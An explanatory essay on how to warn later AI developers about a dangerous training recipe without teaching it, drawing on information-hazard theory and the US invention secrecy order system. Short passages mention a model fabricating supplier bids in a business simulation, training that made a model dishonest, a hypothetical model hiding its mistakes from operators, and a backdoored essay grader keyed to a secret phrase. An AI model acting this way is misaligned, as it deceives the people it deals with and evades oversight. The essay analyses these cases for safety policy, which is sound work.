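# How to warn later AI developers about a dangerous training recipe without teaching it

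## Why can a warning about a training method also teach it?

Companies and researchers who train artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes find that a training method produces a dangerous result. Other developers could use the same method, by accident or on purpose, so whoever finds it has good reason to warn them. But a warning detailed enough to act on may also be detailed enough for someone to copy the method. Governments have faced this problem with weapons, codes, chemicals and pathogens, when they had to tell people about a danger while keeping the working details secret. The United States can even issue an invention secrecy order, which forbids inventors to disclose what they put in a patent application. How much that experience helps with AI depends first on what a training method is and how much of it a warning reveals.

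### What a training recipe is

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts. Developers usually train it first on an enormous body of general text (pre-training), then on smaller sets of example questions and answers (fine-tuning). They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards some over others.

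A training recipe is the data, objective, schedule and scale used to produce a model with certain properties. The objective is what the training rewards or penalises, the schedule is the order and length of the stages, and the scale is the size of the model and the amount of data and computing.

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so training meant to change one behaviour can also change others. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI offered users a choice of personalities and trained its models with a reward for playing the "Nerdy" one well. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but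 during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers unrelated to that personality as in Nerdy ones. Answers that the models had generated, including some that mentioned these creatures, also turned up in later fine-tuning data, which can strengthen such a habit further.

Training data can have side effects even when no reward is involved. Fine-tuning a model on outdated names for birds can leave it answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine-learning researchers to predict what ordinary-looking training data would do to a model. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, so a developer who only reads through the data before training has little protection. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same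 datasets, which suggests that software may catch much of what people miss.

The data alone does not determine the outcome, either. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that an earlier round of fine-tuning can make the effects of a later round spread more widely, even when the two rounds aim at different behaviours. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to snapshots of a model saved at different points in its pre-training. Some became measurably more misaligned (further from what the model's developers intend) and others slightly safer. Someone who copies only the data may therefore not get the dangerous result, which is mildly reassuring for anyone writing a warning. But a careful developer who tries the data on one model and sees nothing wrong may wrongly conclude that the warning was a false alarm.

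### How much detail a warning needs

The warning is for later developers, meaning anyone who trains a model after someone else has found the hazard. The least it could give them is notice, which is information that a hazard exists, with or without further detail. "Some rewards have odd side effects" is notice, but it is nearly useless. OpenAI's staff had seen the creatures multiplying for months before they found the cause, and GPT-5.5 began training in that time, so it had the habit too. Knowing the symptom did not help the staff avoid it, because they needed to know which reward to remove and which words to filter out of the data.

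Each detail a warning gives about what causes a dangerous effect narrows the search, both for careful developers who want to avoid the effect and for anyone who wants to reproduce it. If the warning cuts a thousand possible causes to ten, both groups have only ten to check.

A developer can avoid a whole class of training without knowing which method in it is dangerous, while someone trying to copy the recipe has to find a version that works. A warning can therefore name only the class. But the class may include training that developers have good reasons to want, and the broader it is, the more of them will ignore the advice.

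Computer security researchers have debated the same trade-off for decades. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, contrast two ways of reporting a software flaw. In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. They point out that hiding a flaw does not stop attackers from discovering it, and that publication teaches other designers what not to do. Both points apply to training recipes. Coordinated disclosure, however, requires a maker who can be told and a flaw that can be repaired. A training recipe has no single maker, some of the later developers may not have started work yet, and no patch will stop the recipe from working for someone who trains their own model.

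### Information hazards

The general problem is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom sets aside the harm done by falsehoods, which suits this subject because an inaccurate warning about a training recipe would be a different kind of failure.

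Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can create risk, and three of them apply here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. The idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and merely demonstrating that such a bomb works shows others that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that anybody could already look up. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary does not know which are most promising, so public worry about one of them is a clue.

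In a warning about AI training, the data hazard would be the dataset itself or the exact settings of the training run. The idea hazard would be the bare statement that a certain class of training has a certain effect. The attention hazard would come from a safety notice that cites a published paper few people had read. An author can cut the data and keep the idea, but the idea is much harder to cut because the later developer needs it. Editing can't remove the attention hazard, since a warning is meant to attract attention.

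Saying nothing leaves others to repeat accidents, and it can also backfire. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often does, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes that a committee review each decision to withhold research, and it holds that researchers can disclose a restriction and its basic rationale without defeating it, so that outsiders can audit the decision. That seems right when the rationale can stay general ("this dataset could help someone build a weapon"). But if the reason for secrecy is that a surprising class of training has a dangerous effect, stating the reason gives away the idea, and only the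 data stays protected.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. The paper describes this result as a potential attention hazard, citing Bostrom, but still reports it in aggregate, without operational detail, on the ground that concealment would obscure a fast-changing risk and hinder efforts to govern it. Such detail is easier to leave out here than in a warning about a training recipe. An official can plan around the size of an effect without knowing how to produce it, but a developer needs to know at least something about a recipe to avoid it.

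### Accidents, temptations and misuse

How much a warning can safely include depends largely on whether anyone would want the result it describes. An accident hazard is a training recipe whose bad result no developer wants. The goblins are a harmless example. OpenAI published the cause, the figures and the fix, and it is hard to think of anyone who could misuse them. It is usually best to describe accident hazards openly, in as much detail as other developers need, because someone who copied the recipe would gain nothing.

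A few people might welcome a result that ordinary developers dread. For example, a company might accidentally train a model to hide its mistakes from its operators, and a saboteur could see that as an opportunity. Someone who finds a hazard may not be able to tell how many people would want to exploit it.

A temptation hazard is a training recipe that brings a real gain at a safety cost, so some developers may use it despite a warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes one. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in holding its own against adversarial agents. The company found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

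The new model then did worse on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 at its maximum effort setting and $5,787 at the high setting, while Opus 4.7 had finished with $10,937 and $7,971 at the same settings. Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 4.8 was easier for scammers to fool and worse at negotiating with other agents. The two models also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the training had helped.

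A competitor who reads that account learns that the training has a cost and also that it may pay. Telling such a reader what to avoid is not enough. The warning has to persuade, which takes evidence about the harm and preferably a safer way to the same gain. Anthropic reports that it is working on training to improve business ability while keeping the model's behaviour honest and ethical. The pull remains strong in the meantime. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that a later model, Opus 5, set a record mean balance of $11,182 in a new Vending-Bench run while fabricating supplier bids. A score cannot reveal what in the training lay behind it, but profit and dishonesty had again arrived together. (Bostrom has a "temptation hazard" of his own, with a different meaning: information that tempts the person who receives it, as a vivid account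 of a fine wine might tempt a recovering alcoholic.)

A misuse hazard is a training recipe whose dangerous result some people want. For example, a recipe might make an essay-marking model give top marks to any essay containing a secret phrase. Schools would benefit from knowing that such models can exist and from having a test to detect them, but an explanation of how to plant the phrase would help cheats more than teachers. In such cases, the author may have to leave out the method or share it only with a few people who have a reason to know it. If the result were serious enough, even naming the effect in public might be unwise, because the effect is what a malicious reader wants.

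People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities already face this choice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some of that testing as an area of mutual interest, but cautions that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) notes that sharing detailed methods would let more government institutes run these tests, but a leak could help malicious actors bring out the same abilities. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it asked one of its own models to check a draft of the Opus 4.8 report for omissions. It wanted to be as transparent as it could, with a few exceptions, one being that it did not want to "call undue attention to misuse vectors".

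### The patent bargain and its exception

Patents are meant to teach. An inventor discloses an invention to the public and in return receives exclusive rights over it for a limited time. As the Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) explains, the patent must contain enough technical information for a scientist skilled in the field to make and use the invention with reasonable experimentation, a requirement known as enablement. Someone warning about a misuse hazard wants to alert readers to it without meeting that requirement.

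Secrecy orders are an exception to the patent bargain. If the US government judges that publishing an invention would harm national security, it can order the patent application's contents kept secret and withhold the patent while the order lasts. Congress created these orders to stop disclosure. How much notice they also give, and to whom, needs separate examination.

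## How does an invention secrecy order work, and whom does it inform?

The US government issued its first secrecy orders during the First World War and revived them in the Second as a temporary measure. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) recounts that by 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime powers and release the patents still held back. Congress extended the system into peacetime that year with the Invention Secrecy Act. The Act now forms sections 181 to 188 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, and the patent office's rules are in Part 5 of Title 37 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

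Suppose an engineer with no government contract invents a device that scrambles radio calls and applies for a US patent on it.

### From application to order

Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen every application on arrival for content that might affect national security. *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2023), a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners, describes the procedure. Examiners who read the application later must also watch for sensitive material, including anything the engineer adds by amendment.

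If the screeners flag the scrambler, the commissioner for patents lets the defence agencies inspect the application. Within the Department of Defense, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) circulates it electronically to the armed services and sends back their joint recommendation, according to DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*. Everyone who inspects the application signs a dated acknowledgement, which goes into its file. The patent office does not publish the application until at least six months after filing or three months after referral, whichever is later.

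Section 181 of the U.S. Code, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, sets two thresholds for a secrecy order on a private invention. The commissioner refers an application if disclosure *might* be detrimental to national security, and an order follows only if a defence agency concludes that disclosure *would* be. When the government has a property interest in the invention, "might" is enough for both steps. An order on a private invention like the engineer's is usually called a John Doe order.

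Once an agency asks for a secrecy order, the patent commissioner must issue it. In 1980, a committee of the U.S. Congress complained that the patent office was just carrying out other agencies' requests for secrecy.

### What the order forbids

The order covers both the patent application and the invention itself, in any form someone might publish it. Under the rules in the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, the engineer may not reveal the invention, or even unpublished details of it, to anyone who did not already know of it, including the engineer's own employees. The order also covers any other patent application that contains a significant part of the same material.

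Under a secrecy order, examiners with security clearances continue to study the application in a secure location, as the USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* describes. If they find the invention patentable, they tell the engineer, but the office will not grant the patent while the order lasts. If they reject it, the engineer must still appeal to keep the application pending, although the appeal board will normally not hear the appeal until the order ends.

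The engineer can petition for a permit to tell particular people about the invention. The petition has to give the reason for telling them and describe any security clearances they are known to hold. A company that repeatedly needs the same consent can ask for a general permit.

Under section 186, the U.S. Code's *Penalty* provision, a person who knows of the secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, and the engineer then loses the patent and any claim against the government over it. Because the criminal penalty applies only to people who know of the order, the government has to notify people before it can punish them for disclosing the invention.

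### The three types of order

The patent office issues three types of order, which differ mainly in whom the holder may tell.

| Type | What the application contains | Whom the holder may tell |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unclassified technology with military or space uses, subject to export controls | Business contacts who know of the order, with an export licence where the law requires one |
| II | Classified or classifiable information, where the owner has a security agreement with the Department of Defense | People with clearance for information at that level |
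| III | Other information whose disclosure would harm national security, including classifiable information where the owner has no such agreement | Nobody without the commissioner's written consent, though the order often comes with a permit that relaxes this |

If the agencies thought the scrambler could be classified, the engineer would probably get a Type III order. A defence contractor with the same device would get a Type II order and could discuss it with cleared colleagues. The engineer's order is stricter because the engineer, unlike the contractor, has never agreed to the rules for handling classified information.

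The Type I order is the closest to a warning passed along with the technology. According to the USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), it lets the holder make and sell the invention as long as everyone involved knows about the order. These people also receive the technical details, so the arrangement suits a supplier and a customer who both need them but doesn't help a stranger who needs to know only that a danger exists.

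Type II orders had a different fault in 1991. They gave the classification level but did not mark which parts of the application were sensitive, so holders had to treat every page as classified.

### Filing abroad

Secrecy in one country does little if the inventor can publish through another country's patent office, so anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file abroad. Filing a US application counts as a request for one. If the screeners flag nothing, the office grants the licence and usually records it on the filing receipt. An inventor who doesn't receive a licence this way can petition separately or wait six months after the US filing, when no licence is needed unless a secrecy order has arrived. An inventor who files abroad without a required licence can lose the US patent and be fined or imprisoned, although the office can forgive a genuine error afterwards.

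Most filings under these rules come from people with no secrecy order. The USPTO expects about 7,300 filings a year, including 6,342 expedited licence requests with no corresponding US application, according to PRIA's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms* (2025).

The engineer can also get an early hint from the licence. If the receipt comes without one, a reviewer may have taken an interest in the application. When the office revokes a licence, it has usually decided on a second look that the application should go to the defence agencies.

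An inventor whose patent application is under a secrecy order can still file it in some allied countries. Under a NATO agreement signed in Paris in 1960, a member country that receives an application already under another member's secrecy order automatically imposes a matching order. The United States has reciprocal arrangements with 18 countries, including some outside NATO, such as Australia and Japan. It has none with the European Patent Office, so an inventor has to file in each European country separately. The petition to file abroad must name everyone who will handle the papers on the way and should vouch for their "loyalty and integrity". Filing abroad informs more officials about the invention without informing the public in any of the countries.

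### How an order ends, and who pays

An order normally lasts one year. The agency that requested it can have it renewed for another year, any number of times, by determining that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime an order lasts until a year after hostilities end, and in a declared national emergency until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, and the committee of the U.S. Congress found that this allowed orders to continue without review until March 1979.

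The engineer can petition to end the order early. The usual argument is that the order is futile because the information is already public, and the petition must include copies of the publications. If the commissioner refuses, the engineer has sixty days to appeal to the secretary of commerce.

The engineer can sometimes free the application from the secrecy order by deleting the sensitive passages. The patent office allows this only if what remains still meets the enablement requirement. If the sensitive part is what makes the scrambler work, no shortened version can be patented.

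The engineer has a right to compensation, but the 1980 House report, quoted by Nestor, called that right "more illusory than real". Once the patent office has confirmed that it would grant the patent if not for the order, the engineer can apply to the agency that asked for the order. If the two sides cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the engineer can sue. But lost profits are hard to prove for a product that nobody was allowed to sell.

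Challenging an order as a restriction on free speech is harder still. Nestor describes the Damnjanovics, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. In 2015 a court refused to hear their First Amendment argument because the government had already lifted the order and the injury was in the past. But if an inventor sues while an order is in force, the government may invoke its privilege to keep state secrets out of court.

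### What the inventor and the public learn

The government learns the most from this system. Locke's *The Invention Secrecy Act* describes the patent office as a funnel through which officials can collect information about new technologies before the public hears of them.

The engineer learns that the scrambler is sensitive and what the law now forbids, but often not why. Nestor points out that the standard application form refers applicants to a regulation on secrecy orders, and that neither explains what might count as a threat. An explanation is sometimes available after an order arrives, but the engineer has to ask the agency that requested it which parts are sensitive. The patent office also cautions applicants not to take an order as a sign that the invention is valuable or that the government plans to use it.

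What the engineer must tell people who already know about the invention depends on their nationality and location. If the engineer has described the scrambler to a US citizen in the United States, the engineer must promptly tell that person about the order and the penalties. If the listener was a foreign national, or anyone in a foreign country, the engineer must not mention the order and must instead report the person's name and address to the patent office. The rule comes without a reason, but one is easy to guess. The penalties may deter the citizen, but a foreign listener may be beyond the reach of US law, and hearing about the order would mostly show that person that the conversation was worth remembering. This is the attention hazard that Bostrom described, and it is the clearest case in the procedure of officials judging that a bare warning could do more harm than silence.

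The public learns nothing about the individual invention. The patent office does not publish the application, and staff move it from the electronic filing system to a paper file.

### Rival inventors, and inventors who never file

If a second engineer independently invents the same scrambler, nobody warns them, even if the government has decided that the design is dangerous. The first order legally covers any application that discloses a significant part of the secret invention, but the second engineer cannot know that. They learn of the problem only if they file an application and a reviewer notices the overlap.

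A secrecy order can delay one inventor's patent while a rival patents the same device. The USPTO's *Secrecy Order Cases* gives the example of two applications that disclose the same transistor. One presents it as a commercial component, while the other describes it as part of a missile control circuit and receives a secrecy order. The office should grant the commercial inventor's patent, which puts the transistor on public record.

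Ordinarily the office might have held an interference, a proceeding to settle which of two applicants invented something first. It will not start one while an order is in force, because each side has the right to read the other's application. The office gives up a fair contest between the inventors to keep the rival from learning that someone else had the same idea and that the government considered it sensitive. The missile inventor can ask for an interference after the order ends, if the rival's patent has not expired by then.

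The Act does not cover an inventor who never applies for a patent, though other laws, such as those on exports and atomic energy, may still apply. The engineer could keep the scrambler as a trade secret or post the design online. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, said of one inventor that if he had published in academic journals "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

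Nestor argues that a 2013 change to patent law widened this gap. Inventors can now disclose an invention anywhere and still apply for a US patent within a year, by which time a secrecy order would achieve little. How often this happens is unclear. Many other countries are stricter about early disclosure, so an inventor who wants foreign patents still has good reason to file before disclosing.

The Act doesn't help an inventor who *wants* secrecy, either. Nestor describes the case of Farag, who applied for a patent on a cheap way to separate uranium isotopes, which could be used for peaceful purposes or for bombs. He asked the government to impose a secrecy order, but the Departments of Defense and Energy refused. He sued, and in 2007 a court ruled that he lacked standing because the danger of someone reading his application was "too remote and generalized." The agencies may well have been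 right about his process. But under this system, a person who discovers something hazardous can't make the government keep it secret and has no official channel for warning others.

### The category list

Defence agencies give the screeners a guide to what to look for, called the Patent Security Category Review List. It sorts technology into broad groups, such as vehicles and power supply, with specific entries under each. In 1991 the screeners also used the government's lists of export-controlled goods, munitions and militarily critical technologies.

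A 1971 version of the list is public. It includes chemical warfare agents, self-sealing aircraft fuel tanks, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed to an entry for solar generators more than 20% efficient and questioned whether publishing such an invention could harm the country. The government had refused to release the list then in use. Nestor reports that a 2009 version was later released with almost everything blacked out except the group headings, which matched those of 1971.

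There is an argument for hiding the list. It gives inventors useful notice that efficient solar generators are sensitive, but the 20% figure also shows foreign engineers roughly where the US military thought the technology began to matter. Comparing two editions could also reveal which subjects had become interesting in between. Officials defend this kind of secrecy by arguing that an adversary can assemble harmless-looking fragments into something damaging, which lawyers call the mosaic theory.

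Nestor replies that critics accuse officials of using the theory to hide embarrassments, and that Britain released a similar list in 2008 with few deletions. Some British entries are as broad as "amphibious equipment", while others describe specific kinds of radiation protection. The two countries accept each other's secret applications, so Nestor presumes their lists overlap and doubts that the American deletions were necessary.

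That argument seems persuasive for the names of classes but less so for numerical thresholds, from which readers can learn more about what to aim for. But names alone can be too vague to help. Nestor does not think the group headings give inventors proper notice, and that seems right, because someone designing an inflatable raft in the 1970s would have learned very little from the word "vehicles".

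### The encryption orders of 1978

Two secrecy orders on encryption inventions drew public attention to the work they covered. The orders came when relations between the NSA and university cryptographers were already tense. In 1977 an NSA employee named Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, suggesting that a planned symposium on cryptography might break the law. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts that the IEEE held the symposium anyway, and that faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that their universities would support them. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

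In October of that year a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device. Its inventor was George Davida, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Six months later the patent office wrote to tell him that the device was under a secrecy order.

The applicant could have petitioned on the ground that the material was already public. Bremer (1978), writing on the applicant's behalf in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, explained that the applicant did not use the formal remedies and that action by the university's administration had apparently got the order lifted. The order ended in June, after about two months. Higher Education Daily's *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* (1978) reported that a university official described the affair to a Senate subcommittee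 the following week, so the order brought Davida's name and subject before Congress even though it had forbidden him to discuss his device.

The other invention was the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio. Carl Nicolai invented it with William Raike, a mathematician at the US Navy's postgraduate school, and two others. The device cost about $100, far less than similar ones. Time reported that NSA officials offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and that the inventors turned down both before the trouble with their patent began.

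NSA officials disagreed about whether the scrambler was worth hiding. A declassified agency history, quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that two of the agency's directorates opposed classification. The scrambler used spread spectrum, which spreads a signal across many frequencies. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, noted that so many unclassified systems already did this that it was "too late to try to close the door". A passage of the history quoted in Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) gives the opposing view that the scrambler was potentially dangerous. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security" and asked for the order.

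The inventors fought the order publicly, and the government withdrew it later in 1978. A reader of Schneier's site has pointed out that they had little time to claim foreign patent rights. The reader reckoned that the deadline was 20 October and that the inventors must have met it, because they later received a Canadian patent. The reader also thought the patent was worthless. If so, the order made a minor device famous, much as Thatcher's ban made *Spycatcher* famous.

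Davida and Inman testified at U.S. congressional hearings in 1980 on the government's classification of private ideas. By then Inman was looking for an arrangement that scientists would accept. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, convened a study group, which recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

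Unlike a secrecy order, voluntary review could reach researchers who had never applied for a patent. It also let authors find out which passages worried the agency and publish the rest. But it depended on authors choosing to take part, and when one agreed to a cut, other researchers had no way of knowing what was missing.

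## What do the records of secrecy orders show?

The public can find out how many secret inventions there are, but not what they are. The patent office releases annual totals under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, publishes them. The table combines the latest edition of the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which covers fiscal years up to 2024, with figures for 2015 to 2019 from an earlier edition. The fiscal year ends on 30 September.

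| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 95 | 36 | 5,579 |
| 2016 | 121 | 20 | 5,680 |
| 2017 | 132 | 28 | 5,784 |
| 2018 | 85 | 77 | 5,792 |
| 2019 | 88 | 2 | 5,878 |
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

The total has grown every year since fiscal 2005, when it was 4,915 (Aftergood, 2006, *Patent Office Reports on Invention Secrecy*). The jump in new orders in 2024 came mostly from the Navy, which requested 168, and the Air Force, which requested 113. The table doesn't include a reason for the jump.

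Most orders cover inventions that government laboratories or contractors made with public money. In those cases, as the Federation of American Scientists put it, the secrecy "amounts to the government silencing itself". John Doe orders, which cover private inventions, are fewer, and their number varies widely from year to year. There were 53 in 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2007), and 49 in 2016. From 2020 to 2024 the annual counts were 21, 29, 1, 25 and 0.

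The count of zero John Doe orders is odd, because in the same year the patent office issued 102 Type III orders, the kind that a private inventor with no security agreement would probably get. Perhaps all 102 went to applicants with some government connection, or officials changed how they count. The table also gives only the John Doe orders issued each year, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 6,471 orders in force bind private inventors.

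The figures for fiscal 2025 are less certain. Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, gave 6,543 orders in force and 18 John Doe orders in his talk *Your patent sucks*. He named no source, and the Federation's table stops a year earlier, so neither the Federation nor the patent office confirms his figures. They are plausible, because an increase of 72 orders in force would be close to the yearly average before the jump in 2024.

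### The figure of 50 a year

A much lower number came up in court in 2025. President Trump had ended collective bargaining for patent office staff on national security grounds, and two unions sued, in a case that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Weather Service Employees Organization v. Trump* lists as ongoing. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, the unions argued that only about 50 of the 600,000 applications received each year end up under a secrecy order. (Government Executive (2025) reported an earlier version of the claim, in which the screening itself applied to only 50 applications. That can't be right, because staff screen them all.)

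Much of the gap between 50 and 6,471 arises because the first figure covers one year's new orders and the second covers all orders in force, which agencies keep renewing. But 50 is also low for new orders. It is close to the 45 issued in fiscal 2020, but the average for 2020 to 2024 was 135. The unions may have used an old figure. They may also have left out applications that contractors had already marked as classified, since screeners don't have to discover those. A low number also suited their argument that national security is a tiny part of the office's work, though even 356 orders amount to only about one application in 1,700, so the choice of figure hardly affects that argument.

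The unions also told the court that 25 examiners do the screening and spend little more than two minutes on each application. That may be enough time to recognise a missile guidance system, but an invention with a less obvious danger could easily get through. The number of orders is therefore a poor guide to the number of hazardous inventions.

### Two hundred years to clear the list

At the end of fiscal 2016, 5,680 secrecy orders were in force. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the government lifted 28 of them, or about 0.5%, the following year. At 28 a year, lifting them all would take about 200 years, even if the government issued no new orders.

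The time needed to clear the existing secrecy orders is hard to estimate from a single year, because the number lifted varies so much. It would take about 75 years at the 2018 rate of 77 orders a year, and nearly 2,900 years at the 2019 rate of two. Over the ten years in the table, the government lifted 244 orders, or about 24 a year, and at that rate the 2024 stock would take about 265 years to clear. In practice it would never clear, because the government issued 1,195 new orders in the same decade.

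A typical order doesn't necessarily last for centuries. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been under secrecy orders. Among those with American owners, the orders had lasted 4.1 years on average, and the most common length was one year. But this sample leaves out orders that were still in force. The two findings are consistent if many orders end within a few years and the rest last for decades. The pace also seems to have slowed, since the 2,542 patents average about 134 for each year of filing, well above the recent 24 a year.

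Some old secrets are surely still dangerous, such as a fifty-year-old nuclear weapon design, so the slow pace doesn't prove that agencies keep orders they no longer need. Few holders complain, either. In *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), the USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order, fewer than one for every thousand in force. It estimates that a petition takes a lawyer three hours and costs about $1,650, so cost is probably not the main deterrent. Many holders are contractors who may be content with secrecy, while a private inventor may not know what worried the agency, which makes the order hard to challenge.

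The Second World War provides better evidence of inertia. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) quotes an official who wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. Any one of four agencies could trigger an order, but the patent office would lift it only if all four agreed. Yet when the War Production Board, one of the four, reviewed the 1,700 applications it had recommended for secrecy, nearly all were free of their orders by September 1945.

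That autumn the government ended every remaining order except those an agency specifically asked to keep. Fewer than 800 of about 11,200 were still in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Peace had removed much of the need for secrecy, but the episode suggests that the number of orders depends heavily on whether officials have to justify keeping an order or ending it. The present law requires agencies to reconsider each order every year, but how carefully they do so is not public.

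### What wartime secrecy did to later invention

Because almost all the wartime orders ended together, Gross, an economist at Duke University, could use them to study the drawbacks of secrecy. He found 8,475 of the secret applications in the files of wartime agencies, and 6,353 of those had become patents by 1979. He left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because the government had exempted them from the general release. For comparison, he used 13,131 patents that officials had considered keeping secret but did not.

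Gross measured follow-on invention mainly by citations, which are references in later patents to earlier ones. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, and the secret patents received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Comparing the two groups directly would therefore have misled him, so he compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An application from 1940 could have been secret for five years by the time of the general release, while one from 1945 had been secret for months at most. Gross checked whether the gap between secret patents and ordinary ones of the same type and year changed with the filing date.

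Secrecy reduced later citations of patents from applicants outside the government's wartime research programme. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than those from 1940, after allowing for the trend in ordinary patents. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but let through showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years later. The difference then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed work that built on these inventions more than it prevented it.

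Gross found no clear effect across all applicants together, which weakens the result. He also found none for contractors in the research programme, possibly because they could ask for permission to share secret work, especially with military suppliers. If that is the reason, sharing within a controlled group avoids much of the harm of secrecy, though these contractors also had a government customer and other advantages.

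Firms also changed direction. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than a firm with almost no secret applications there. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s, and small firms reacted most. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks it more likely that firms did less research in those fields, because large firms could have relied on trade secrets more easily, yet they reacted less.

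Gross looked for effects on sales by searching five catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont, published between 1938 and 1956, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a given catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The catalogues cover only one company, and rivals may have sold products that did the same job. National Cash Register risked losing its patent rights in Britain because an American secrecy order barred it from pursuing its application there.

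Gross also found signs that the orders worked. In books and in the text of other patents, new terms from the titles of secret patents were no more common than other new terms until 1945, when their use jumped. The orders, together with other wartime security, seem to have kept the subjects out of print. But this absence is weak evidence that nobody else had made the same inventions. An American who had made one and applied for a patent would probably have received an order too, and kept quiet.

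The study has other gaps. Patents did not list their citations until February 1947, so Gross could not count follow-on work from before then. About a quarter of the orders are missing from his data, which probably makes the effects look smaller than they were. A larger problem is that findings from a world war may not apply to later periods. The government put about one application in 25 under an order during the war, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015.

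### Peacetime orders

De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied the secrecy orders of the 1980s and 1990s. They could not count citations to a patent that was still secret, so they looked at the older patents that the secret application had cited. If secrecy interrupts a line of research, those older patents should attract fewer citations too. The researchers matched 505 of them with 1,244 similar patents cited by ordinary applications. Before the secrecy order, the two groups had received the same number of citations on average.

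While the orders were in force, the patents that secret inventions built on received about 40% fewer citations than the matched patents, or 29% fewer by a different statistical method. The gap widened for five years after publication, so peacetime secrecy may do more lasting damage than Gross found in wartime.

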